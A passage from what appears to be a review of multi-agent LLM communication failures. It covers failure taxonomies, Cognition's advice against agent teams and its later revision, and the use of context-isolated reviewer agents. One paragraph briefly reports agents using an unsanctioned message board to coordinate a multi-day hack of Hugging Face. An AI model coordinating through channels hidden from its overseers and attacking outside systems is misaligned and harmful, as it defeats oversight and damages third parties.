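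Withheld information accounted for only 0.85% of the labelled failures and ignoring another agent's input for only 1.90%, while failing to ask for clarification accounted for 6.80%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, repeats an earlier breakdown in which "inter-agent misalignment" caused about 37% of failures. That category covers much more than missing facts, including agents that restart a conversation or act against their own reasoning, so the 37% doesn't measure how often an agent lacked something that its partner had seen.

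The shares might be small because of how the studied systems were built, which would make them weaker evidence against the idea that private observations are the main problem for these teams. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems shared an orchestrator (a program that directs the agents) and a workspace. Agents that can all read the same files have few private facts to withhold. The study's models also date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may fail differently. When agents act for different people, withholding information may also be correct. For example, an agent that negotiates for a buyer shouldn't tell the seller's agent the most its client would pay.

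Agents seem to withhold information more often when the facts are divided among them. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same 14 types to conversations between small models, on tasks that included HiddenBench. A language-model judge marked information withholding in 18.5% of the conversations. The 0.85% is a share of failures, not conversations, so the ratio of the two figures is not meaningful. After training meant to improve collaboration, the agents ignored each other's input less often and were less likely to go ahead without asking for clarification. Withholding stayed almost the same, at 18.7%.

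Agents can also have the relevant message and fail to act on it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed failed discussions that ran for several rounds and found that the causes included settling on an answer too soon and ignoring corrections, as well as incorrect reasoning. Because it studied only failed runs, it doesn't show how often successful teams do the same things. Catalogues of failures generally have a similar limit, since they leave out the cases where a communication channel prevented a failure.

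Agents may also communicate through a channel that nobody meant them to have. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Cognition's advice and its revision

In June 2025 Cognition, which sells the software-writing agent Devin, advised other developers not to build teams of agents. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of two agents building a clone of the game Flappy Bird. The agent assigned the background misunderstands and builds something like Super Mario Bros., and the agent assigned the bird builds one that doesn't move like the original. Copying the user's request to both agents helps only partly, because much of what matters comes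 up later, in the conversation with the user or while an agent is exploring the code. Yan therefore recommends that agents share their full records, not just selected messages.

Even two agents that start from the same record may choose different visual styles if they work at the same time, since neither can see what the other is doing. Yan summarizes this as "actions carry implicit decisions". He recommends using a single agent that does everything in sequence by default and, for very long tasks, a model that compresses the history, which he admits is hard to get right. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which reports a session with Yan, compares splitting up a task to a game of telephone.

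A choice of style is a private event that the agent itself creates, like the robot's coin toss. The designer can specify the style in the instructions before the agents start, and both will then follow it without communicating. Yan blames assumptions "not prescribed upfront". But instructions cannot cover a bug that one agent finds halfway through the work, so the other agent will need a message about it.

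This was a vendor's opinion, based on experience with its own product and without any published comparison. Cognition also had a commercial interest in single agents, because Devin was one. Ten months later, it partly changed its position. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that some teams of agents now work well in Cognition's products, mostly those in which one agent makes all the changes and others advise it. He still considers loose groups of agents negotiating with each other "mostly a distraction".

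Cognition had also begun to let one Devin manage others. Yan reports that "agents assume they share state with their children when they don't", where the children are the agents a manager starts. A might make the same mistake in the plant by expecting B, its copy, to know about the fault. The agents Yan describes could send messages, but by default they didn't pass their discoveries on to the rest of the team. He thinks this is because nobody had trained them in situations where they needed to, and he expects better training to help. He says the remaining problems are "all communication problems".

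One of Yan's results goes against the advice to share everything. Cognition has a second agent review the code that Devin writes, and the review finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. It works best when the reviewer hasn't seen the first agent's earlier context. Yan says this is because models reason less well over long records, and because a reviewer without the instructions has to question things that the first agent took for granted. He adds that two agents with the same model aren't biased in the way one person reviewing their own work would be, because what they do depends on their context. Cognition therefore deliberately gives two copies of the same strategy different observations.

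The reviewer still reads the new code and sends its findings back to the first agent, which has the user's request and can discard any that don't apply. Yan found the same need for two-way communication when a smaller model consulted a stronger one. If the smaller model had never opened an important file, the stronger one tended to guess what was in it. It worked better for the stronger model to tell the smaller one to read the file and ask again.
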